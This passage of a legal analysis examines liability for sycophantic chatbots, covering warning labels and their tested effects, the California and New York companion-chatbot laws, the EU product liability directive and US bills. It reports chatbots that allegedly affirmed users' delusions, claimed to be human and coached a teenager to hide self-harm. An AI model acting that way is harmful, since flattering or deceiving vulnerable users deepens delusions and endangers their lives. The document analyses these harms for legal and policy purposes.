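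The safer model is about as likely to fail once in ten attempts as the original was on the first try. One bad reply after several good ones may do less damage than ten bad ones in a row, but the replay can't show how much less. The user might equally have accepted the first good answer or switched to a competitor's app.

An expert could have another language model play the user, as Dohnány and colleagues did in their simulation of a suspicious man, and run whole conversations from the first message. But the results would depend on how stubborn she made the simulated user, and the two sides would hire experts who made different choices. She would do better to report results for a range of users, from one who accepts the first correction to one who accepts none. If the safer model produces much better conversations across most of that range, the jury can draw a conclusion without knowing which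 simulated user the real one resembled.

Replay can also test only what the safer model would have said, not what the user would then have done. If there is an 85 per cent chance that the safer model would have avoided the reply, and a 50 per cent chance that the user would then have lived, the chance that the safer model would have saved him is about 43 per cent. That is below 50 per cent, so the plaintiff loses. To win, she needs evidence from psychiatrists, family members and the user's own messages that his chance of survival without the reply was nearly 60 per cent. Replay is therefore most useful when one reply came shortly before the injury and the user had been wavering, and least useful in a case like Brooks's, where each reply over three weeks influenced the next message.

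## Whether a warning can be adequate in a conversation

A company could warn people about an agreeable model instead of retraining it. The Raines and Megan Garcia both allege that the companies they sued failed to warn. A plaintiff can bring a warning claim as negligence, so it may survive a ruling that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, and she doesn't have to describe a better model. But she must show that a warning would have changed what happened, and experiments suggest that this will be hard when the person who needed the warning was the user.

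### What makes a warning adequate

Courts have no formula for an adequate warning, but they mostly look at its content, prominence, timing and audience. The warning must describe the danger and how serious it could be. "Use with ventilation" is a poor warning for a glue whose vapour can explode. The warning must also be hard to miss, unlike the small print in the smoke detector pamphlet in *Carruth*. It must arrive while people can still act on it, and it must reach the person in danger or someone who can protect them, usually a parent in the case of a child's medicine.

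Sellers need not warn about obvious or generally known dangers, such as the sharpness of a knife. Such warnings add no information and make important warnings easier to overlook. A chatbot company can argue that everyone now knows chatbots flatter people. This argument is reasonable for gushing praise but weaker for a reply about the user's own marriage or theory, because a person can know that flattery is common without recognising it when he receives it. Far fewer people know that long conversations with a chatbot might feed a delusion.

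The plaintiff must then prove causation. Some states, including New Jersey, presume that people would have heeded an adequate warning, so the defendant must offer evidence that this user would not have. The presumption is most useful when the user has died and cannot testify. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a federal court in California declined to apply it in a suit by a widow whose husband had killed himself shortly after starting an antidepressant. She lost because she had no evidence that a stronger warning would have changed his doctor's decision to prescribe the drug. The plaintiffs in the coordinated California suits will probably need similar evidence.

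### The ruling on warnings in Garcia

The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the mother's warning claim failed because she had not alleged that she monitored her son's use of technology, used parental controls or routinely read the warnings that come with software.

Florida law gives this argument some support. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that a plaintiff cannot recover for an inadequate label that she never read, or for a missing warning about a risk she already understood. But Judge Conway knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff "to plead a history of heeding warnings". She held that it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app and looked for more help if she had known the dangers.

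A defendant could raise this argument again at trial, where the mother has to prove what she would have done if warned. Garcia would have had a good answer, since Sewell's parents did act on the problems they could see. His therapist blamed social media for his troubles, and a warning to parents might have corrected that mistake while he was still in treatment. Kaley's mother gave similar testimony in *K.G.M.*, where Judge Kuhl let a warning claim go to the jury.

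The Florida rule on unread labels could still defeat a plaintiff who ignored a clear notice on the screen. The rule should matter less when the company put its warning in the terms of service, because the plaintiff is then complaining that hardly anyone would have seen it.

### What the usual notice leaves out

ChatGPT has long displayed a warning near the message box that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The warning doesn't mention that the errors tend to favour whatever the user already believes.

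The omission matters because the two kinds of error call for different precautions. Suppose a chatbot randomly gets one question in ten wrong. Someone who asks the same question in three separate conversations will get three wrong answers only about once in 1,000 tries, so asking again is a sensible check. If the chatbot is wrong because it follows the user's belief, the same belief will influence all three answers. A user who knows only that chatbots make mistakes might well do what Allan Brooks did and keep asking for a reality check.

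The line also does not mention dependence. A company could warn people about it when they sign up, but that would be long before most of them needed the warning. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork about seven months before he died, and a warning about emotional reliance would probably have seemed irrelevant to him then. The product may also change after sign-up, as GPT-4o did several times.

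Some courts require a manufacturer to warn customers after the sale if it learns of a serious danger and can identify and reach the people at risk. Carmakers have to track down owners who have moved or sold the car. A chatbot company can show every user a message the next time they open the app, so announcing a problem only on its blog is hard to justify.

### Warnings that the chatbot contradicts

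In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), a woman died of a blood disease after taking an antibiotic. The manufacturer had warned doctors about the disease, but it had also promoted the drug heavily. The Supreme Court of California held that a jury could find the promotion had cancelled out the warning.

A chatbot can cancel out a warning more directly, because it talks to the user in the same window as the warning. Character.AI displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up, yet Garcia alleged that many of them insisted they were real people when users asked. The app also offered characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist". Conway let Garcia sue over this under Florida's consumer protection law as well, partly because Garcia alleged that Sewell had believed the characters were real.

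Google's defence in *Gavalas* raises the same problem. According to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, the company said that Gemini had repeatedly referred Jonathan Gavalas to a crisis hotline, while his family alleges a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide". Both accounts could be true, in which case Gavalas received the referrals and the encouragement from the same source and had to decide which to believe. A jury might reasonably find that a hotline number was not an adequate warning when it came from a persona that called him its husband.

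Companies can avoid some of this by using separate software to display warnings that the model cannot alter. But every user still sees the same sentence or two, next to thousands of words written for that user specifically.

### Experiments on warning labels

The most relevant experiment comes from Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The other three saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

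- **AI label:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy label:** a statement that the chatbot is AI, with a warning that it may side with users and affirm them when they are mistaken.
- **Impact label:** the sycophancy label, with a further sentence about negative effects on relationships and well-being.

The table gives the difference between each labelled group and the unlabelled one in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 counts as small.

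| Outcome | AI label | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it was objective | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
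| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

None of the differences in the last two rows is statistically significant. People who read that the chatbot might wrongly agree with them trusted it a little less, but they were about as sure as other participants that they had been in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the labels did not make people feel less understood or cared for, and they suggest that sycophancy may influence people through those feelings. They cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings also failed to reduce overconfidence after political discussions with a sycophantic AI.

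The result is a little less decisive than the paper's title. The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. The margins of error for the two sycophancy warnings include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 in people's belief that they were in the right, so a small benefit remains possible. It would probably undo only part of the harm. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an assumed figure), a reduction of 0.20 would be 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. In Cheng and colleagues' earlier live-chat experiment, people who used a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points further in the right than those who used a critical one.

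*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a larger effect from a different kind of notice. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including one to hide its aim of persuading them.

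The label probably failed because participants already knew they had been talking to an AI. At least 98 per cent in every group knew this, including those who saw no label. A reminder that a chatbot is a machine is therefore much like a warning that a knife is sharp, at least for healthy adults. It may still help a child, or someone like Sewell whose chatbot claims to be human.

The success of the fuller notice suggests that companies should explain why a chatbot agrees with people, for example by saying that they trained it partly on users' ratings. But the experiment concerned opinions about public policy, and people may find it easier to discount a campaign's arguments than praise for themselves. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that the effect may fade as people get used to the notice.

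Warnings might also do harm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label can give people a false sense that they understand the system, which other research links to greater reliance on its advice. A blunt reminder that nobody is there could also make someone whose only confidant is a chatbot feel more alone. Neither experiment tested people in crisis.

### Why a warning does not excuse the design

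These findings weaken a failure-to-warn claim, since the defendant can argue that a label would not have changed what the user did. But they strengthen a design claim. Under comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement, a company that can reasonably design a danger out of its product generally must do so if a warning would leave a significant risk. Warnings can fail, according to the comment, because some users never see them and others are inattentive or have little motivation to follow them.

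The Supreme Court of Texas applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, ignoring a prominent label that forbade this and showed a worker thrown into the air by an explosion. The tyre exploded and badly injured him. The court upheld the finding of a design defect despite the clear warning, because a safer tyre was available.

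The older rule was more favourable to manufacturers. Under a comment to section 402A of the Second Restatement, a product is not defective if it carries a warning and would be safe for anyone who followed it. In a state that still follows that comment, a company could argue that a prominent notice about sycophancy means its chatbot is not defective. The plaintiff's best answer is that people cannot follow "don't be persuaded" in the way they can follow "don't fit this tyre to that wheel".

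When a plaintiff claims both defective design and failure to warn, an expert who testifies that labels don't work helps the design claim but damages the claim that a label would have saved the user. The easiest way to avoid this conflict is to base the warning claim on what a parent would have done. Neither experiment tested warnings to parents, who are not under the chatbot's influence and can take away the phone.

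### The notices in California and New York

Two states already require companies to give chatbot users certain notices. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", defined as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because people use it for far more than that, though OpenAI could dispute this.

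New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) contains the required reminders, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* sets out the rule on crisis referrals.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | For every user when a conversation starts, at most once a day |
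| Repeated reminder | At least every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | At least every three hours for every user |
| Suicidal users | Referral to a crisis service, under a protocol to prevent harmful content | Referral to a crisis service |
| General caution | Companion chatbots may not suit some minors | None |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |
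| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* stresses that the two states' laws differ in who can sue. Mitrani gives the size of the New York penalties in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

Neither law requires a warning about the chatbot's tendency to agree with users, or about delusions or dependence, although California's suggestion to take a break comes close to addressing dependence. Both focus on telling users that the chatbot is a machine, the message that had no measurable effect in either experiment. The required reminders are also infrequent. A teenager who chats from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. must get only two, and one who stops every couple of hours may get none.

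A California plaintiff must show that she was injured "as a result of" the violation. A company that failed to remind a girl that its chatbot was not human will argue that she already knew. A claim about crisis referrals should be easier to prove, because the company's duty is to stop the chatbot from producing suicide content, not merely to inform the user.

The statute could still help people whom negligence law leaves out. It covers anyone who suffers "injury in fact", a phrase lawyers normally read broadly, so a user with only financial or emotional losses might be able to sue. Brooks could not, because his delusion came before the law. Complying with the statute does not protect a company from other claims, because the California Legislature made the statute's duties "cumulative". A jury could therefore find OpenAI's warnings inadequate even if the company had given every required notice.

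### Emma v. Google

In November 2026, the parents of a thirteen-year-old girl in North Carolina invoked the California statute in a suit against Google. Their lawyers call her Emma. The plaintiffs allege that a chatbot based on Gemini appeared in her search results on her school-issued laptop, according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). She began using it heavily in December 2025 and by March was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. It allegedly convinced her that she had several severe psychological disorders, coached her to hide her self-harm from her family, and helped her plan her funeral.

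The warning that saved Emma came from a product made by a company other than Google. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) reports that the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral" on 17 March. According to her lawyers, the alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier, and the counsellor contacted the family. Emma's mother, who was out that evening, signed in to the account remotely and saw Emma typing a suicide note. Emma's father then stepped in. The complaint alleges that Google's products never issued "an alert of any kind".

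The family filed the suit in a California state court on 2 November, and the case moved to federal court two days later, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Emma's case shows why the audience for a warning matters. Her parents say they did not know she had access to Gemini, so no warning in Google's terms or on her screen could have reached them. They also allege that Google withholds student accounts' chat records from parents and schools. Emma herself once asked how to stop her "addiction of asking ai random questions". That was an especially good time for a warning about dependence, and a company could write software to recognise such a question.

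Several of the California duties apply only if the company knows the user is a minor. Google would have trouble denying that it knew this when a school gave the account to a thirteen-year-old. It has a better argument that a search tool is not a companion chatbot. The plaintiffs can reply that the definition depends partly on what the system can do, and that this one helped a child plan her funeral, which a tool used only for research would not have done.

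A later California law deals with the problem of audience more directly. The law, signed by Governor Newsom on 10 September 2026, requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

### Drafting a better warning

A company that took all of this seriously might write something like the following:

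> This chatbot tends to agree with its users, even when they are wrong. If it supports a belief or plan that people close to you doubt, that does not make you right, and asking it again will not settle the question. Long conversations may strengthen false beliefs or make you rely on it too much. Before you act on what it tells you, show this conversation to someone you trust.

Separate software would display the notice across the whole screen until the user closed it. He would see it in his first conversation, after two hours of use in a day, and whenever the company's safety system detected signs of delusion or self-harm. Parents of users under 18 would receive their own version.

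The wording is much better than "can make mistakes", because it describes which way the chatbot tends to err and gives the user something to do. The notice is also hard to miss. Its timing depends on how well the company can detect a crisis. Suppose the safety system recognises 90 per cent of the 560,000 weekly users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would show the notice to 504,000 people who need it and about 8 million who don't. That many false alarms would be a serious objection to ending users' conversations, but a healthy user can close an unnecessary notice in a few seconds. The greater danger is that people who see the notice often will stop reading it.

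A harder problem is that some users may misread the warning. Stein-Erik Soelberg allegedly believed that his family was spying on him, and he might have taken the reference to "people close to you" as further proof. A user that isolated might think "someone you trust" means the chatbot. Notifying a parent is an option only for minors, and many adults would object if the company contacted their relatives.

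The draft also resembles the impact label that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, so it might lower people's opinion of the chatbot without changing what they do. Unlike that label, it appears at a particular moment and recommends a particular step, which could make it more effective, but that would need to be tested.

Finally, the user can close the notice and ask the chatbot whether it applies to him. A sycophantic model may well tell him that it doesn't. To prevent this, the company would have to train the model to maintain the warning when a user disputes it. The company would then struggle to argue that it could not have trained the model to do the same with true statements on other subjects.

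## Statutes that change the test

Judges have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, whether a delusion without physical injury is a harm that courts compensate, or whether a company "designed" a tendency that nobody there intended. A legislature can settle all three questions in a short statute. The European Union has mostly settled them. In the United States, California has passed one narrow rule, and a bill in Congress would go much further, but there is little sign that it will pass.

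### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable without fault for damage caused by defective products, and member states may not adopt stricter or looser rules except where it allows. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's phone or the company's own computers, even if the company gives it away as part of its business. The recitals, which guide judges but don't bind them, name AI systems as an example. Describing ChatGPT as a "software based service", as OpenAI does, would therefore not help the company much in Europe if it argued that ChatGPT isn't a product.

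The directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and loss of personal data. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which the recitals limit to harm that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. A psychotic episode would probably qualify, but embarrassment over a failed theory would not. Lost money alone does not count, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses, but wages lost because of the illness do.

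A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, how people will foreseeably use the product, and the needs of the group the product is meant for. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. The test resembles California's consumer expectations test, but it applies to complicated products as well as simple ones. The standard depends on what people are entitled to expect, so a company should not be able to lower it by selling flattering chatbots until everyone is used to them. According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

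The claimant doesn't have to describe a safer design, although one would be useful evidence. The existence of a better product, including a later update, does not by itself prove a defect. The court may also consider a recall or other safety measure by the company, which could include a rollback like OpenAI's in April 2025.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm. This comes close to directly answering the argument that nobody chose sycophancy. The recital is mainly about changes after release, while a chatbot usually acquires its sycophancy in training. But it would be odd to hold a company liable for behaviour that emerges later and excuse it for behaviour present from the start.

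### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to compile new documents from its records and to present technical material in an understandable form. In a sycophancy case, the company might have to produce a readable summary of how often each version of a model endorsed delusions in testing.

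If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned, like a bottle that explodes in normal use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. No one can yet call psychosis a typical result of sycophancy, but judges could reach that view after enough similar cases.

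Another presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link. The claimant then need only show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

How much this helps depends on what "likely" means. Courts in some European countries normally require a high degree of probability, so a claimant there would gain a lot. A Californian plaintiff already needs to show only that causation is more likely than not. In the replay example, the safer model had a 43 per cent chance of saving the user. If European judges take "likely" to mean more than half, his mother loses in Europe as well as in California. If they accept a lower figure, she gets the presumption, but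 the company will use the same 43 per cent to rebut it.

### The undiscoverable defect

A company escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company's own ignorance is not a defence. The relevant period includes the time the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can still send updates. A chatbot company would therefore have trouble relying on what researchers knew at launch if they learned more while the model was still in use.

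This defence is unlikely to work for sycophancy in general, because researchers had measured it by 2023. It might work for an odd tendency that appears only after weeks of conversation with a particular kind of user. Member states can keep existing rules that deny the defence, or deny it for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it.

Manufacturers can also normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product, but not when it comes from software or updates within their control. If an update makes a chatbot sycophantic, the company cannot defend itself by showing that the original version was not defective.

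### When the directive applies

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. It will not, therefore, help anyone GPT-4o injured in 2025. How it applies to a long-running service is less clear. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT has been on the European market for years, while a claimant would argue that each new model is a new product.

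A claimant could also argue that an update was a "substantial modification", which makes the modified product count as new. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, the update must create or increase a risk and must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the company's first risk assessment did not foresee. Oddly, a company that foresaw the change in that assessment could therefore have a better argument that the old law still applies.

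Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Searches in early December found no count of how many had done so. Delay would not be unusual. *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 countries over electricity market rules alone. The Commission can take a late government to court, but an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until her country has written it into law. Until then, she would depend on the country's existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

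### A sycophancy claim in Europe

Suppose a French woman starts using a chatbot released in February 2027. Over two months, it endorses her growing belief that her neighbours are poisoning her. A hospital treats her for psychosis, and she loses her job. France has transposed the directive, so the chatbot counts as a product, her psychosis counts as a recognised injury, and she can claim her lost wages.

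The company's best argument would be that the chatbot's words hurt her, rather than the software. The recitals exclude information, such as media files and e-books, from the definition of a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, much as the American court had held in the mushroom case, *Winter*.

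The French claimant can answer that a newspaper is a fixed text, whereas the directive expressly covers AI systems and its recitals state that software can cause damage "through its execution". She would challenge how the model generally responds to paranoid users and use her own conversations as evidence. Her reading seems better, because the directive would cover little of what chatbots do if it excluded everything they write. But no court has decided the point, so European judges could also find it hard to separate design from content.

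| Issue | California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot a product? | Undecided | Yes, but information is not |
| Psychological injury without physical harm | Recoverable only in narrow circumstances | Covered if medically recognised |
| Defect | Consumer expectations, or risks against benefits | Safety the public is entitled to expect |
| Burden of proof on defect | The company must justify its design once the plaintiff shows causation | On the claimant, with presumptions |
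| Causation | More likely than not | National standard, with presumptions |
| Undiscoverable defect | Generally no defence to strict liability for a design | A defence, unless national law removes it |
| Contract terms limiting liability | Courts refuse to enforce them in strict liability | Not allowed |
| Punitive damages | Possible | None provided |

The difference between Californian and European law matters most for someone like Allan Brooks, if a doctor diagnosed his delusion as an illness. He might recover little in California and a substantial amount in Europe. The Raines, who are suing over a death, may be better off in California if a court there accepts that ChatGPT is a product, because the state offers them a jury, wide discovery and possible punitive damages.

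### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. They argue in the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, that AI companies often rush products to market without designing them for safety. The bill would make every AI system a product under federal law, and it defines AI systems broadly enough to include spam filters.

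The bill's definition of "design" matters most for sycophancy. It includes the choice of training data, training, testing and fine-tuning, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". Ramakrishnan and Sharkey disagree about whether a developer's training and testing choices fit product liability, and the bill would settle that in Sharkey's favour. It also defines harm to include financial and reputational injury and emotional distress, all of which Brooks claims. The definition of harm also covers distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive.

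Under the bill, a plaintiff could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling it in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to users. The last claim is strict liability, worded almost as it is in section 402A. To win on careless design, she would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill doesn't clearly apply that requirement to strict liability, so the two sides would probably dispute whether a plaintiff can avoid it by pleading strict liability alone.

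Under the bill, a developer could be liable for failing to warn of a risk only if it knew of the risk or had reason to foresee it. It would not have to warn about an open and obvious risk, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18. Terms of use could not waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit the developer's liability, a rule that would probably make OpenAI's "sole risk" clause unenforceable.

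The bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could pass stronger protections. A plaintiff in Ohio, where the product liability statute covers only tangible things, would gain a federal claim. A California plaintiff could still use *Barker*, which doesn't require proof of an alternative design. The bill would also apply to any suit filed after it passed, even if the injury happened earlier, and the National Law Review notes that this could raise due process objections. The bill's findings describe its rules as not "implicating expressive speech", but that description wouldn't bind the courts, so companies would still raise First Amendment defenses.

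Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI. In June 2026, the bill tracker wtfvote.us's page *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

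### California's AB 316

California has already passed a much smaller measure, *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Lawyers usually call the law AB 316, after the bill that created it.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which a defendant had won with this argument. It gave Air Canada as an example of a company that tried. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal rejected that and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

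The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators responded in September 2025 with amendments that preserve other defences and still let a company present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

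AB 316 therefore leaves intact OpenAI's main arguments in *Raine*, which concern causation and misuse. Its effect on the argument that sycophancy is not a design is less certain. OpenAI could say that it is disputing whether there was a defect, which the plaintiff must prove anyway, rather than blaming the AI. A judge might accept that if the company's evidence was about what its staff chose and tested. If its point was simply that the model became sycophantic by itself, the judge could fairly exclude it.

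Kristie Carrier relies on the statute in her complaint, although her daughter died about six months before it took effect. California courts generally don't apply new statutes to past events unless the legislature clearly intended it. Carrier could answer that the law only limits what a defendant may argue at a trial that hasn't happened yet.

### Proposals to override state law

Congress could also take state claims away. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour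 unions and consumer advocates also opposed it (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

Ordinary product liability law does not target AI, so suits like *Raine* would probably survive such wording. AB 316 is more likely to be blocked, because it applies only to AI. Small differences in the text could matter a great deal. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat propeller killed a woman who fell into the water. A federal statute barred states from enforcing their own boat safety "law or regulation", but the Supreme Court let her husband sue over the missing propeller guard. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a federal statute barred states from imposing different "requirements" on medical devices, and the Court held that it blocked a patient's injury claims over a burst catheter.

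Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The duty would help injured people if they could sue to enforce it, but would hurt them if Congress made it the only standard and left enforcement to an agency. In October, a House Democrat proposed a draft meant to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

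### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, is drafting Principles on civil liability for AI rather than a Restatement, because there are too few decisions on AI to restate. Its Council approved the project in October 2024, according to *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Mark Geistfeld, the New York University law professor leading the work, says the aim is to find "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require" (Ballard Spahr's *Today’s Podcast Episode* (2026)).

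The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* limits the project to bodily injury and property damage. That covers a suicide but probably not a delusion that harms only someone's finances and reputation. Ramakrishnan is also a reporter (one of the project's drafters), so his case for negligence may have some influence on the final text. Geistfeld has been working on whether AI systems are products. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), he notes that courts decide this by comparing a system's output with tangible products, and argues that nobody has properly explained why tangibility should matter.

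The project had produced only preliminary drafts by May 2026, and the institute scheduled a meeting for 30 October to discuss another. The judge in the San Francisco cases will probably have to rule on whether ChatGPT is a product before the Principles are finished.

### Legislatures or courts

The best reason to legislate is that courts answer legal questions slowly, or not at all if the parties settle, as they did in *Garcia*. Whether software is a product depends little on the facts of any one injury, so there is little to gain from having fifty states decide it separately. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also argues for changing the law, but mainly because of the risks from AI agents.

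Europeans are having a similar argument about rules that go beyond defective products. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded new liability rules in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, is enough. But the AI Act mostly sets duties for companies, which regulators enforce, and a fine paid to a regulator does not compensate the person who was hurt.

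The case for leaving the matter to courts is stronger when it comes to defining a defect, because the evidence on sycophancy's risks and benefits is still thin. A judge can decide one case on the evidence about one model, and a later judge can depart from that reasoning when better evidence appears. A statute is much harder to correct. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 with internet forums in mind, and thirty years later courts were still arguing about how it applied to infinite scroll.

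Broad liability could also be expensive. Because defects in opaque systems are so hard to prove, some scholars would make AI companies pay for the injuries they cause even without proof of a defect. One article on the American Law Institute's project page argues that these scholars overlook how much this would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. The directive and the AI LEAD Act do not go that far, since each still requires a defect, carelessness or a broken promise.

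Legislatures could sensibly decide that chatbots are products, which injuries count and what evidence companies must hand over, and leave courts to decide whether a particular model was too agreeable. Legislators would also have to deal with a problem that liability creates. Michael Celone and colleagues argue that companies investigate and document AI failures less thoroughly because plaintiffs can use the findings against them (summarised in Legal Theory Blog, *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor*, 2026). A cautious lawyer would now advise a company not to write an account like OpenAI's of the April 2025 update. A statute could require companies to test for sycophancy and keep the results, so that a company that never tested would be worse off in court than one that tested and found a problem.
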